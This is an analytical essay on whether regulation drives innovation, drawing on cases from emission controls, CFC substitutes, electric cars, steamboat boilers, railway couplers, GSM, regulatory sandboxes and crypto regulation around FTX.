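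Once scrubbers were no longer required in the 1990s, only plants that expected to gain from one would install it, and those plants probably wanted high removal rates anyway. This is the main reason to doubt that trading alone caused the later improvement. Popp controls for the price of low-sulphur coal and the sulphur content of the coal each plant burned, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The EPA had also told permit applicants in 1987 to start from the strictest control available, so some of the pressure for cleaner scrubbers came before trading. The evidence that the old rule produced cost savings and little else is stronger than the evidence for the effect of trading alone.

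### The ozone layer: did the substitutes already exist?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases and liquids that manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, make foam and clean microchips. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. A few manufacturers began to look for substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and saw little sign of a law that would make anyone buy them.

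In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required high-income countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete phase-out. Within a decade of the agreement, production and consumption had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

A popular explanation is that the treaty was easy because substitutes already existed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun switching to safe alternatives. If so, the treaty did little to change research. Dugoua tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared these with other industrial chemicals that had similar trends before 1987 but no connection to ozone.

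Patents on the substitutes were rare and roughly flat until 1987. Over the next five years, each chemical appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400 per cent on a base of 5.4. The increase in articles was over 500 per cent. A second method treats the 14 chemicals as one group and compares it with a weighted average of other chemicals, built to match the group. This method gives smaller increases of 135 per cent for patents and 177 per cent for articles. The smaller figures are safer because 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one chemical, and the first method counts those patents more than once.

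The evidence suggests that firms had not generally made the discoveries earlier and kept them secret until a treaty made them valuable. Firms with secret discoveries should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed, before a competitor did, but Dugoua's monthly figures show a gradual rise. Newcomers, which could hardly have had old discoveries of their own, also made up 87 per cent of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987. Two large producers, DuPont and Allied, may have had a head start, since they applied within weeks of the signing for some patents that later inventors cited heavily.

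Public alarm about the ozone hole does not explain the rise either. Six of the chemicals were used only in industry, for tasks that shoppers never see, such as cleaning precision parts, yet patents rose sharply for almost all of them too.

Sunstein's claim is still partly right. Chemists had known most of these molecules for decades, and one was already in large-scale production. But they did not know how toxic the molecules were, how to make them cheaply, or how to redesign refrigerators and factories to use them. As with the catalytic converter, the rule prompted the work of turning a known idea into a usable product. That work made later cuts cheaper, which helps to explain why governments that could agree only to halve CFCs in 1987 agreed to abolish them a few years later.

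The protocol led firms to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but it did not limit the warming effect of the substitutes, some of which are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the protocol again to reduce these gases.

### How well the Porter hypothesis holds up

This pattern is common. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah cite recent research finding that environmental regulation moderately increases green innovation. A review that Hounshell co-wrote also found that inventors in Japan, Germany and the United States patented little technology for removing nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from coal plants, until strict rules were in place. Costs then fell as plants gained experience with the technology. Meyers and de Streel conclude that the narrow and weak versions of the Porter hypothesis have reasonable support.

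They call the strong version more controversial but say that some meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support it. The two papers they cite for this offer only limited support. One is a meta-analysis of green innovation, which bears mainly on the weak version. The other examines industries in rich countries and measures "green" productivity, which counts lower pollution as well as higher output. That is a reasonable measure of progress, but it does not show that firms recovered their costs.

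Supporters of the strong version also point out that American environmental rules have done no obvious harm to manufacturers' competitiveness. Palmer and her co-authors explain this more simply, arguing that compliance costs are too small a share of most firms' total spending for any effect to show up. The car industry offers limited support for the strong version. Lee and colleagues found that the 1970 law made American firms more inventive in emission control relative to foreign ones, but the advantage disappeared after the first few years. More patents on exhaust controls also do not necessarily mean higher profits.

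It is also uncertain whether regulating early gives a country's firms the head start that Porter promised. Popp found that power companies in countries that regulated nitrogen oxides late still bought their equipment from domestic firms, although American inventors built on earlier foreign patents. In that industry, the countries that regulated early exported knowledge more than equipment. Meyers and de Streel add that China now dominates many green technologies that European rules encouraged, just as American firms lead in the privacy technology that the GDPR was meant to foster in Europe.

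Innovation also depends on how strict a rule is, and Meyers and de Streel report that studies often find an inverted U. A very weak rule adds some paperwork and changes nothing else, a stricter one makes research worthwhile, and beyond some point firms give up and leave the market.

### Did California's mandate create the electric car?

In September 1990 California ordered the largest carmakers to make 2 per cent of the cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, rising to 10 per cent by 2003. Lee and colleagues say this rule led carmakers to develop such vehicles. Abiri goes further, claiming that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD.

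General Motors was working on electric cars before California adopted the rule. It had shown its prototype, the Impact, eight months earlier, and regulators took it as evidence that the target was possible. The production model, the EV1, reached drivers in late 1996, but the company built only about 1,100. The first EV1s used lead-acid batteries, which are heavy and store little energy. In 1996 California dropped the targets for the years before 2003, and it later weakened those that remained. The mandate was not enough on its own, and electric cars took twenty years longer to become common.

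Lithium-ion batteries made electric cars practical, and they came from consumer electronics. Sony first sold them in 1991 for video cameras, and phone and laptop makers then paid for years of improvement. The price of a car battery pack fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, partly because government subsidies for buyers and factories helped manufacturers produce on a larger scale.

Countries that relied on other policies provide a rough check on the effect of California's sales requirement. Norway never required carmakers to sell electric cars, but exempted buyers from heavy taxes, and by 2024 almost nine in ten new cars there were electric. After years of subsidies, China was already the largest market for electric cars when it introduced a requirement similar to California's. Neither case shows what would have happened without California's requirement. Norwegians, for example, bought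 cars that companies had developed for larger markets, some of which had mandates or emission limits.

The mandate did help Tesla at a critical time. Carmakers that sold too few electric cars could comply by buying credits from those that sold more. In early 2013 Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million, after earning $68 million from these credits. But Tesla also had a federal loan of $465 million, and its American buyers could claim a tax credit of up to $7,500. The mandate probably brought electric cars forward by some years, but better batteries and subsidies did more to make them common.

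### When a rule can turn research

A regulator must be able to measure the harm, or firms cannot know what to aim for and courts cannot tell whether they have achieved it. Car exhaust can be measured in grams per mile and sulphur dioxide in tons. Poor measurement held up the airbag rule, which the US Department of Transportation tried to impose at about the same time as the Clean Air Act and which carmakers also resisted. In 1972 a federal court sent the rule back because the government had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough to give repeatable results. Airbags became compulsory on all new American cars only in the late 1990s. Meyers and de Streel think digital rules face a similar problem because privacy and fundamental rights are harder to quantify than emissions, and the same question arises about the harms of AI.

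There must also be an alternative within reach, though it need not be on sale. In 1970 catalytic converters had worked in tests, and in 1987 chemists knew which molecules to try, but in 1990 nobody had a battery that could compete with a tank of petrol. Regulators find it hard to judge whether an alternative is within reach because the firms that know most have a reason to be pessimistic. Suppliers who hope to sell the new device have a reason to be optimistic, and the EPA learned a good deal by hearing both. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency assessed the technology itself between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to suspend the limits.

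Firms must also believe the deadline will hold. CFC research stopped when regulation looked unlikely, and patents on exhaust controls declined as Congress put off the final limits. But a deadline that can never move is risky, because a regulator who has misjudged the technology must choose between closing factories and backing down completely. The interim limits of 1973 avoided that choice by giving carmakers more time while still requiring enough progress to put converters on most cars.

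Freedom of method matters partly because regulators cannot know which solution will win. Honda met the 1975 limits with an engine that burned fuel more cleanly and needed no converter, while Ford and General Motors used different types of converter. A rule that required converters would have ruled out Honda's engine. Freedom of method alone does not reward a firm for doing better than the limit, but permit trading does, because a plant can sell a permit for each ton of emissions it avoids. A regulator can also tighten a fixed limit as technology improves, but firms that expect this may hesitate to reveal what they can do. Popp mentions this risk without testing it. The Montreal Protocol reduced the risk by leaving the market open to newcomers, who had no old product to protect and could profit from proving that a stricter limit was possible.

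## Rules that build trust and certainty: steam boilers, railways and common standards

Limits on exhaust fumes and CFCs gave inventors a new problem to work on. Other rules help a technology spread by convincing customers that it is safe, getting rival firms to use compatible equipment, or letting investors know what the law will be.

### Why good providers leave a market

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described, with the example of second-hand cars, how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. The same can happen with a service if half the providers are good, half are bad, and buyers cannot tell which are which.

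| | Good provider | Bad provider |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to a customer | 100 | 20 |
| Cost of providing it | 70 | 10 |

Customers who cannot tell good providers from bad ones expect an average value of 60 and will pay no more than that. Good providers would lose at least 10 on every sale, so they leave. Customers then realise that only bad providers remain and pay at most 20. The market loses the sales that created 30 in value, leaving only those that create 10.

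Good providers return to the market if they can buy a certificate for 10 that bad providers can't get. Their cost rises to 80, but customers will now pay them up to 100. In a market of ten providers, total value rises from 50 to 150 if bad providers may still sell without a certificate, or to 100 if the law bans them.

The certificate works only if bad providers cannot get it. If anyone can buy one for 10, customers learn nothing and again offer 60. It also helps only if the market is failing without it. If seven providers in ten are good, customers will pay up to 76, the good ones stay, and the market creates 240 without a certificate. Making one compulsory would cut that to 140.

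### Two steamboat laws

Steamboats opened the American interior, but their boilers often exploded. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 explosions on western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country in the three decades after 1816. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but each state's law covered only travel within its borders. In April 1838 the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress then passed the first federal safety regulation.

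An inspection under the 1838 law resembled the certificate that anyone can buy. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that the law required two inspections a year but gave no criteria for them. The inspector's only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each visit. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. A report to the U.S. Congress soon afterwards found that the law "falls far short of effectually shielding the public".

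A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service that the government paid for. Every year, inspectors tested each boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. They could order repairs, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it.

The yearly figures that Langlois and his co-authors compiled for the western rivers give these averages:

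| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before federal law | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52, under the first law | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60, under the second law | 2.3 | 28 |

Boat travel had been getting safer per mile since the 1820s, so the improvement this table shows after each law may not be due to the law. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, and for the age and crowding of the boats, they found no detectable effect from the 1838 law but a large one from the 1852 law. In 1853, explosions per mile were less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted, and in 1860 they were a little over half. On that trend, the rate would still have been above its 1853 level in 1860, so the 1852 law seems to have brought safer boilers more than seven years sooner.

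The study has no comparison group of rivers without the law, and other things changed at about the same time. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers stopped when the boat did. A new pump that kept running while the boat was stopped came into wide use just before 1852. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising federally funded experiments from the 1830s, in which the Franklin Institute of Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have improved safety more than the rules did. But they found no effect when they tested 1848 and 1850 as hypothetical start dates for the law, which is hard to explain if knowledge and pumps caused most of the improvement.

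A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. The 1852 figure is probably too high for explosions alone, since Langlois and colleagues' data imply about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in that entire year.

The lemons argument also predicts that trust will bring in customers, but there is no sign of that here. Passenger travel on the western rivers grew by 55 per cent in the five years before the law took effect and by 39 per cent in the five years after. Competition from railways may have hidden some benefit from the law. But Americans were already travelling by steamboat in very large numbers, so fear had not driven customers away as it does in the lemons example.

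The law affected inventors. It required steam gauges, and about 30 patents for them appeared between 1850 and 1860, after almost none before. The Treasury had less success when it chose a device itself. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) presents the Evans safety guard, which the department introduced under the new law, as a failure that working engineers resisted. Disasters also continued despite inspection. In April 1865 the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. Design World lists overloading among the causes.

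### Couplers and brakes on American railways

To join two freight cars in the 1880s, a trainman stood between them as they rolled together, guided an iron link into a socket, and dropped a pin through it. Employers judged a man's experience by how many fingers he had lost. To stop the train, trainmen ran along the roofs turning hand brakes. McDonald (1993) reports in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured at work and one in 115 died.

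The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 required couplers that locked automatically and enough power brakes for the engineer to control the train. The deadline was January 1898, but regulators extended it to August 1900. McDonald's figures give the following rates for accidents while coupling and uncoupling:

| Year | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.7 | 49 |
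| 1894 | 1.1 | 35 |
| 1899 | 1.0 | 28 |
| 1901 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1908 | 0.7 | 11 |

The fall in 1894 came too early for the law to explain much of it. A depression that began in 1893 had reduced traffic, so there were fewer cars to couple and fewer inexperienced recruits. The best evidence that the law reduced injuries is the 60 per cent fall in the injury rate between 1899 and 1901, the years before and after the final deadline.

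Railways began buying the new couplers and brakes in 1888, before Congress required them, and the equipment raised productivity as well as safety, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. By 1891 between 75 and 80 per cent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to research notes at Stanford University. The law sped up a change that was already under way. In Aldrich's figures, deaths from coupling fell by more than half among American trainmen between 1889 and 1901, but only by about a fifth among British ones. Something specific to America caused the larger fall, though the comparison cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the railways' own purchases.

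The railways needed a law partly because each company's freight cars travelled over other companies' lines. An automatic coupler is useful only if the next car has a compatible one. If half of all cars have one and trains mix cars at random, both cars in a pair will have one only 25 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of cars have one, that rises to 81 per cent. A company that converts its whole fleet still has to send men between cars whenever it handles a rival's unconverted cars, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to convert first.

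The industry did much of the technical work. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* credits the Master Car Builders' Association, a trade body, with trying to standardise the equipment. Congress also let the railways' association propose the standard height for couplers, and regulators adopted its proposal in June 1893. Railways had generally opposed safety laws because of the cost, but conflicting state laws made a single federal rule more attractive to them. Building trust was a small part of the rule's effect, since the people most at risk already knew how dangerous the old couplers were.

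### One mobile standard or several

A mobile phone also depends on other people's equipment. In the 1980s, western European countries had incompatible networks, so a phone that worked in one country was often useless in the next. European engineers and companies developed a common digital standard called GSM. In 1987 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, told its members to reserve radio frequencies for it.

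A manufacturer could now design one phone for the whole continent. Meyers and de Streel write that Nokia and Ericsson, which had helped develop GSM, became world leaders in network equipment only after the mandate. American regulators instead let operators choose, and several incompatible digital systems competed. By 2000 mobile phones were more common in western Europe than in the United States.

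The standard was only one possible reason for that difference. American operators usually charged customers for receiving calls as well as making them, and local calls from a home telephone were cheap. Both made mobile phones less attractive, whatever standard they used.

Competition also allowed a better technology than GSM to survive in America. The Californian company Qualcomm was developing CDMA, a system in which many calls share the same frequencies and each phone picks out its own by a code. In 1989, before Qualcomm had proved that CDMA worked, the American industry backed a different digital system. A compulsory standard at that point would probably have excluded CDMA, but American operators were free to adopt it and began using it in the mid-1990s. Europe's mandate spread GSM quickly, but the standard that succeeded GSM there used a version of the same technique as CDMA.

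### Why firms wait for a pending rule

Uncertainty about a rule can hold back investment even when the rule might turn out well. Suppose a firm can spend 100 on an irreversible project. A pending rule will determine whether the project returns 150 or 60, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

| Choice | Average gain in today's money |
|---|---|
| Invest now | (150 + 60) ÷ 2 − 100 = 5 |
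| Wait a year and invest only if the rule is favourable | ½ × (150 − 100) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 23 |
| Rule already settled, certain return of 104: invest now | 4 |
| Rule already settled, certain return of 104: wait a year | 4 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 3.6 |

Investing now is profitable on average, but the firm waits so that it can avoid a loss of 40. It would invest now only if the interest rate exceeded 400 per cent. If the rule is settled and guarantees 104, the firm has nothing to learn by waiting and invests at once, even though 104 is less than the average of 105 it could expect before the rule was settled.

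People who quote this argument often omit that the firm would rather have the uncertain rule and the chance to wait, worth 23, than the settled rule, worth 4. If the settled rule guaranteed a return of 60, the firm would never invest. Clarity therefore makes firms decide sooner, but whether they invest depends on the rule's content. Announcing the same rule a year earlier would raise the firm's average gain only from about 23 to 25. Customers might lose more than that from the delay, since they go without the product for a year. Waiting is also less attractive if a rival could take the market in the meantime.

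### Evidence that uncertainty delays investment

Vinals Musquera and Brennen call the harm from regulatory uncertainty one of the clearest findings in the research on regulation and innovation. They cite studies that link uncertainty to less research spending, less risk-taking and fewer patents, and others in which it slowed the use of nanotechnology in medicine. The effect seems to be worst for small firms, which have less money to survive a delay and fewer lawyers to predict the outcome. One of the examples they cite concerns uncertainty over monetary policy, which is not regulation. Like the study of medical devices, these findings don't show whether an unclear rule does more damage than a clear but strict one.

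Removing rules can also create uncertainty. In *Clear Rules, Bold Innovation*, Frazier applies this argument to crypto and American AI law. He criticises the Federal Trade Commission for deleting advice to businesses on how to comply with existing law, because the businesses still had to obey that law but knew less about what it required. Abiri similarly argues that uncertain liability paralyses firms.

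A court case about television recording is a more direct test. The American cable company Cablevision planned to let customers record programmes on its computers instead of on a box at home. Film studios and broadcasters sued for breach of copyright. In August 2008 a federal appeals court ruled for Cablevision, reasoning that the customer made the recording and that playing it back to that customer was not a public performance. The ruling mattered to cloud computing companies, which also store customers' files on distant computers.

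The economist Josh Lerner compared venture capital investment in American and European cloud companies before and after the ruling. He estimated that the ruling brought American companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over about two and a half years. Europe is a reasonable comparison because its companies used the same technology under different copyright law, but the estimate would also include the effect of anything else that made American cloud companies more attractive to investors after 2008.

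The court ruled in the industry's favour, which also weakens the study as evidence that legal clarity attracts investment. In the example above, the ruling turned an even chance of 150 or 60 into a certain 150. An equally clear ruling against Cablevision would have ended the uncertainty too, but investors would probably have stayed away.

### Liability shields

Some laws go further and remove liability. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for what a user had posted, partly because the company moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services from most claims over what their users post. A small company could now let strangers post reviews or videos without checking each one for libel, and it could remove offensive posts without becoming responsible for the rest.

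Section 230 made many online businesses less risky to start, though the EU's similar but more conditional liability shield of 2000 did not produce a European company comparable to Google. Liability shields also leave victims to bear more of the harm. If investment rises after a shield is introduced, that is good evidence that the shield helped businesses grow, but poor evidence that the public gained.

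### The British sandbox

A regulatory sandbox offers a narrower kind of certainty. It lets a firm test a product on a limited number of customers, under supervision, before getting full permission to sell it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first one in November 2015, for financial technology companies (fintechs). Each firm gets a case officer who explains the rules and helps with the application. More than fifty countries have since copied the idea.

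In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied the first five groups of firms to enter the sandbox, 118 in all. After entering, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital, or roughly $700,000, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also found that the firms survived longer and filed more patents.

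The FCA accepts only firms that offer a genuine innovation and a benefit to consumers, and such firms might have attracted investors anyway. The economists therefore compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that entered later, since the FCA eventually chose both. The two groups had similar funding trends before entry, and the date of entry was unrelated to the firms' observable characteristics. A second comparison, with similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same result.

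This answers much of the objection, but timing remains a problem. A firm probably applies when its product is nearly ready, which is also when it would look for money. Most of the extra funding arrived within six months of entry, and the effect was no longer significant after a year. Cornelli and colleagues take this to mean that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval, as in the lemons example. But the pattern would be much the same if firms had timed their applications to match their fundraising.

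Other results suggest that the sandbox itself helped firms raise money. Young and small firms gained most, and more of the money came from foreign investors and first-time backers, who know least about a firm. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, as one would expect if part of the benefit was help with the rules. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found positive spillovers, which is evidence against the possibility that investors moved money from other fintechs to those in the sandbox without increasing the total.

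Both studies measure the benefit of a sandbox in a country that already requires permission to sell financial services. They show that guidance through the rules helps firms, but they cannot show whether those firms would have raised more or less money without the rules.

### Could insurers and brands do the same work?

A sceptic can accept the lemons argument and still see no need for a law. Good providers lose sales when customers cannot identify them, so they have a reason to pay for a certificate themselves. A well-known brand also helps customers identify good providers, because a company that cheats its customers loses their future business.

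Brands work best when customers can learn from experience, as they can with restaurants. Steamboat passengers could learn little about safety this way because the risk on any one trip was small. At the average death rate of 1839–52, a passenger travelling 500 miles had about one chance in 22,000 of dying in an explosion. Even on a badly run boat, almost every passenger would arrive safely and recommend it to friends.

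Britain relied on private inspection of factory boilers long after America had put federal inspectors on steamboats. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes how manufacturers around Manchester founded an inspection association in 1855, partly to remove any excuse for government inspectors. The association sent out 635 invitations and enrolled 271 members. Competitors soon offered insurance as well as inspection, and an insurer saw many more boilers than any one customer did.

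| Decade | Recorded boiler explosions in Britain | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 104 | 209 |
| 1850s | 248 | 486 |
| 1860s | 483 | 710 |

Better records and the spread of steam power explain part of the increase, but deaths grew faster than the horsepower of British engines. These figures show that many owners did not use private inspection, but not that it failed for those who did. Owners often took out a nominal policy, perhaps for £100, to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at stake the insurer sometimes did not inspect. The victims were mostly workers and neighbours, including eight children in a school playground next to a bobbin factory. They had no say in whether the owner bought an inspection, and the courts rarely made him pay for their injuries.

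Electrical goods are a better example for the sceptic. In 1894, American fire insurers backed a testing laboratory, now called UL, whose mark appears on appliances throughout the country. The insurers had good reason to demand honest tests because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. The boiler insurers Bartrip describes risked very little by comparison.

Private bodies can solve coordination problems too. Industry groups wrote the standards for USB plugs and Wi-Fi, which spread around the world without a law requiring them. A computer maker that added a USB port could use it as a selling point at once, because customers could buy devices to plug into it. By contrast, the first railway to convert its freight cars got much less for its money until its rivals converted theirs.

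## The argument from crypto, and whether crypto markets were unregulated

Customers of a crypto company can rarely see what it does with their money, just as steamboat passengers could not inspect a boiler. A crypto token is an entry in a digital ledger that many computers maintain together, and its owner can transfer it without a bank. Bitcoin, the oldest, works as a kind of digital money, while promoters have sold thousands of newer tokens to fund their projects. An exchange is a company through which customers trade tokens for dollars or other tokens. It usually also holds the customers' money and tokens, so in practice a customer has a claim on the company. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to keep its price fixed, usually at one US dollar, by holding dollars in reserve or relying on an automatic trading mechanism.

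### Five premises

The business magazine Verdict wrote that the collapse of FTX, the world's second-biggest crypto exchange, in November 2022 "was a failure of regulation". People who draw a lesson for AI from that collapse and others like it rely on five premises:

1. Crypto markets grew without effective rules.
2. Great harm followed.
3. Known rules would have limited the harm.
4. Those rules would not have cost innovation of comparable value.
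5. AI is similar enough to crypto for the same to hold.

If the first four premises are true, rules would have made crypto better. The fifth extends that conclusion to AI. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 41 per cent sure of the first four together and 33 per cent sure of all five. The premises aren't really independent, and the conclusion could be true for other reasons. But the size of the losses supports only the second premise, which hardly anybody disputes.

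Premise 1 is false in its strongest form. In *Preventing Another FTX*, a law journal note comparing the exchange with the bank Lehman Brothers, Ilyina-Orak writes that FTX had "no regulator at all". But the Bahamas' securities regulator had registered FTX's local subsidiary, under a law written specifically for crypto, more than a year before the exchange failed.

### Three meanings of "unregulated"

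People who call crypto unregulated may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Meaning | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| No law applied | Legislators would have to pass one |
| A law applied, but officials did not enforce it | Officials would need more staff, money or will, and a new law might go unenforced too |
| Officials enforced a law in one place while firms did business from another | Rules would have to reach firms abroad, or countries would have to cooperate |

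The last of these is displacement. All three occurred in crypto before 2022, in different countries and for different products.

### The Howey test and the coin-offering boom

American securities law is much older than crypto. In the 1940s the W. J. Howey Company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to people who knew nothing about farming, and offered to tend the trees and share the profits. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an investment contract, a kind of security. Under the Howey test, a deal is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Anyone who sells securities to the public must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish information about the business, unless an exemption applies.

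This test fits a start-up well when it sells tokens to pay its programmers and tells buyers that the price will rise once the software works. Bitcoin is a poor fit because no company issues it or promises to improve it.

The SEC first applied the test to a public token sale in July 2017, when it concluded that tokens sold by The DAO were securities. The DAO, an investment fund run by software instead of managers, had raised about $150 million from the sale in 2016 before a hacker took about a third of the money. The SEC chose not to pursue an enforcement action, but the law firm Cooley warned in *SEC Publishes Landmark Guidance on Blockchain Tokens* (2017) that later sellers should not expect the same leniency.

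The industry already knew that securities law might apply to tokens. Coinbase, an American exchange, and several other crypto organisations had published a guide to the subject, with a memorandum by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2017). But the SEC's conclusion covered only one token. Farrell Fritz's *SEC Provides Initial Coin Offering Guidance* (2017) pointed out that the agency had not called all such tokens securities, and the SEC (2017) itself said that whether a token was a security would depend on the facts and circumstances of each sale.

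Token sales of this kind, known as initial coin offerings, then boomed, raising more than $5 billion in 2017, most of it after the SEC published its view, and even more in 2018. Very few sellers registered. In December 2017 the SEC stopped a sale by Munchee, which made a restaurant review app, and the company returned the money. The SEC also won court cases against two much larger sellers, the messaging companies Telegram and Kik, in 2020, but by then the boom was over. The law plainly applied to many of these sales, but officials enforced it late and against a small share of sellers.

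### What federal law left out

There was a gap in the regulation of bitcoin. If a token is not a security, the SEC has no authority over ordinary trading in it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which has treated bitcoin as a commodity since 2015, supervises futures and similar contracts. In the ordinary market, where people buy and sell the tokens themselves, it could pursue fraud and manipulation but could not set rules for exchanges. Exchanges also had to register with the Treasury and check their customers' identities, and most states required a licence to transmit money. Those duties mainly target money laundering and do little to govern how an exchange looks after billions of dollars in tokens.

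Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, acknowledged part of this gap. In *Speech by Chair Gensler on Kennedy and Crypto*, delivered in September 2022, he said that the "vast majority" of nearly 10,000 tokens were securities. He added that the few exceptions might account for a significant part of the market's value, and offered to work with Congress if the CFTC needed more power over them. Bitcoin alone made up about two fifths of the market's value. If Gensler was right, federal securities law covered most tokens but a much smaller share of the market's value.

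### New York and Japan

Since 2015, New York has required firms that store or exchange virtual currency for its residents to have a state licence, usually called a BitLicense. A licensed firm must hold as many tokens of each type as it owes its customers, and may not lend or pledge those tokens for its own purposes.

FTX never held a BitLicense, and neither its international exchange nor its American one accepted customers in New York. The licence requirement therefore kept FTX out of the state but did not protect customers elsewhere. It also did not keep out Celsius, an unlicensed crypto lender where more than 26,000 New Yorkers had accounts and which froze withdrawals in June 2022.

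Japan introduced rules for crypto exchanges after the collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading. Mt. Gox went bankrupt in February 2014 after losing about 850,000 bitcoins, most of which belonged to customers. From April 2017, exchanges had to register with Japan's Financial Services Agency and submit to audits. They also had to segregate customer assets, which means keeping customers' money and tokens apart from the firm's own so that the firm cannot spend them and its creditors cannot claim them. FTX had a registered subsidiary in Japan, whose customers got their assets back much earlier than most other FTX customers.

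These two laws refute the claim that nobody had written rules for crypto. They also show that legislators knew by 2017 which duty mattered most to customers.

### FTX in the Bahamas

FTX moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, and Ilyina-Orak cites a report that it left because regulators were becoming more hostile. Verdict suggests instead that slow American lawmaking drove companies such as FTX to the Bahamas, where regulation was even weaker. But FTX's main exchange, FTX.com, was closed to Americans, who had a separate, smaller one.

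The Securities Commission of The Bahamas studied the laws of thirteen jurisdictions and decided to write a new law for crypto rather than extend existing ones. This law, the Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges (DARE) Act, took effect on 14 December 2020. The commission's paper *The Bahamas’ Approach to the Regulation of Digital Asset Businesses* (2023) describes its goal as making the country an international hub for financial technology, and says that regulation and innovation are not mutually exclusive. The law attracted business, and Chambers, a legal guide, reports that many exchanges came, of which FTX was the largest.

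FTX set up its Bahamian subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets, in July 2021. When FTX announced the registration, Blockworks' *FTX to Establish ‘Substantial Presence’ in the Bahamas* quoted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, promising "a close working relationship with local regulators". On 10 November 2022, with customers already unable to withdraw their money, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas suspended the subsidiary's licence and asked a court to put it into liquidation. The Commission's *Securities Commission Statement on Transfer Motion* (2022) says that this was the first action anywhere against an FTX company. According to Chambers, it was also the Commission's first major enforcement action against any crypto exchange.

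The law itself had weaknesses. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *DARE Bill 2023 Consultation Document* (2023) proposed moving the rules on custody, the safekeeping of customers' tokens, from a separate act into the crypto law. It also proposed standards for conflicts of interest and for dealings with connected companies. Both issues were central to the FTX case, because the exchange had passed customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. The Commission says it had begun reviewing the law in April 2022, before FTX failed.

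But weak drafting cannot be the whole explanation, because the Commission also accused FTX of breaking existing law. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Supreme Court Sanctions Agreement for FTX DM Joint Official Liquidators* (2025) describes a claim for penalties against the subsidiary for breaching the DARE Act and a law on reporting transactions. The Commission may have supervised FTX in ways that never became public, but any such supervision did not stop the misuse of customers' money.

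Geography made supervision harder. FTX had more than a hundred companies, and the one that originally ran FTX.com was incorporated in Antigua. The regulator in the Bahamas, a country of about 400,000 people, had registered one subsidiary of a business with customers all over the world. Verdict says that more than 95 per cent of crypto transactions took place on exchanges outside the United States. American law could still apply to such exchanges. Binance, the largest, admitted in 2023 that it had served Americans from abroad without the required registration.

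### "Not liking the message"

Gensler thought the SEC had already made its position clear through The DAO, Munchee and dozens of other cases, and his predecessor, Jay Clayton, had also said that most tokens were securities. "Not liking the message isn't the same thing as not receiving it," Gensler told an audience of securities lawyers. He invited exchanges and lenders to "come in, talk to us, and register", and said the SEC could adapt its disclosure requirements to crypto. The SEC had done this before with securities backed by pools of loans. Its staff worked out suitable disclosures case by case, and the agency wrote them into a formal rule about ten years after the first registration. Fortune (2022) reported that Gensler also argued that crypto would not take off unless the public could trust it, which is the lemons argument again.

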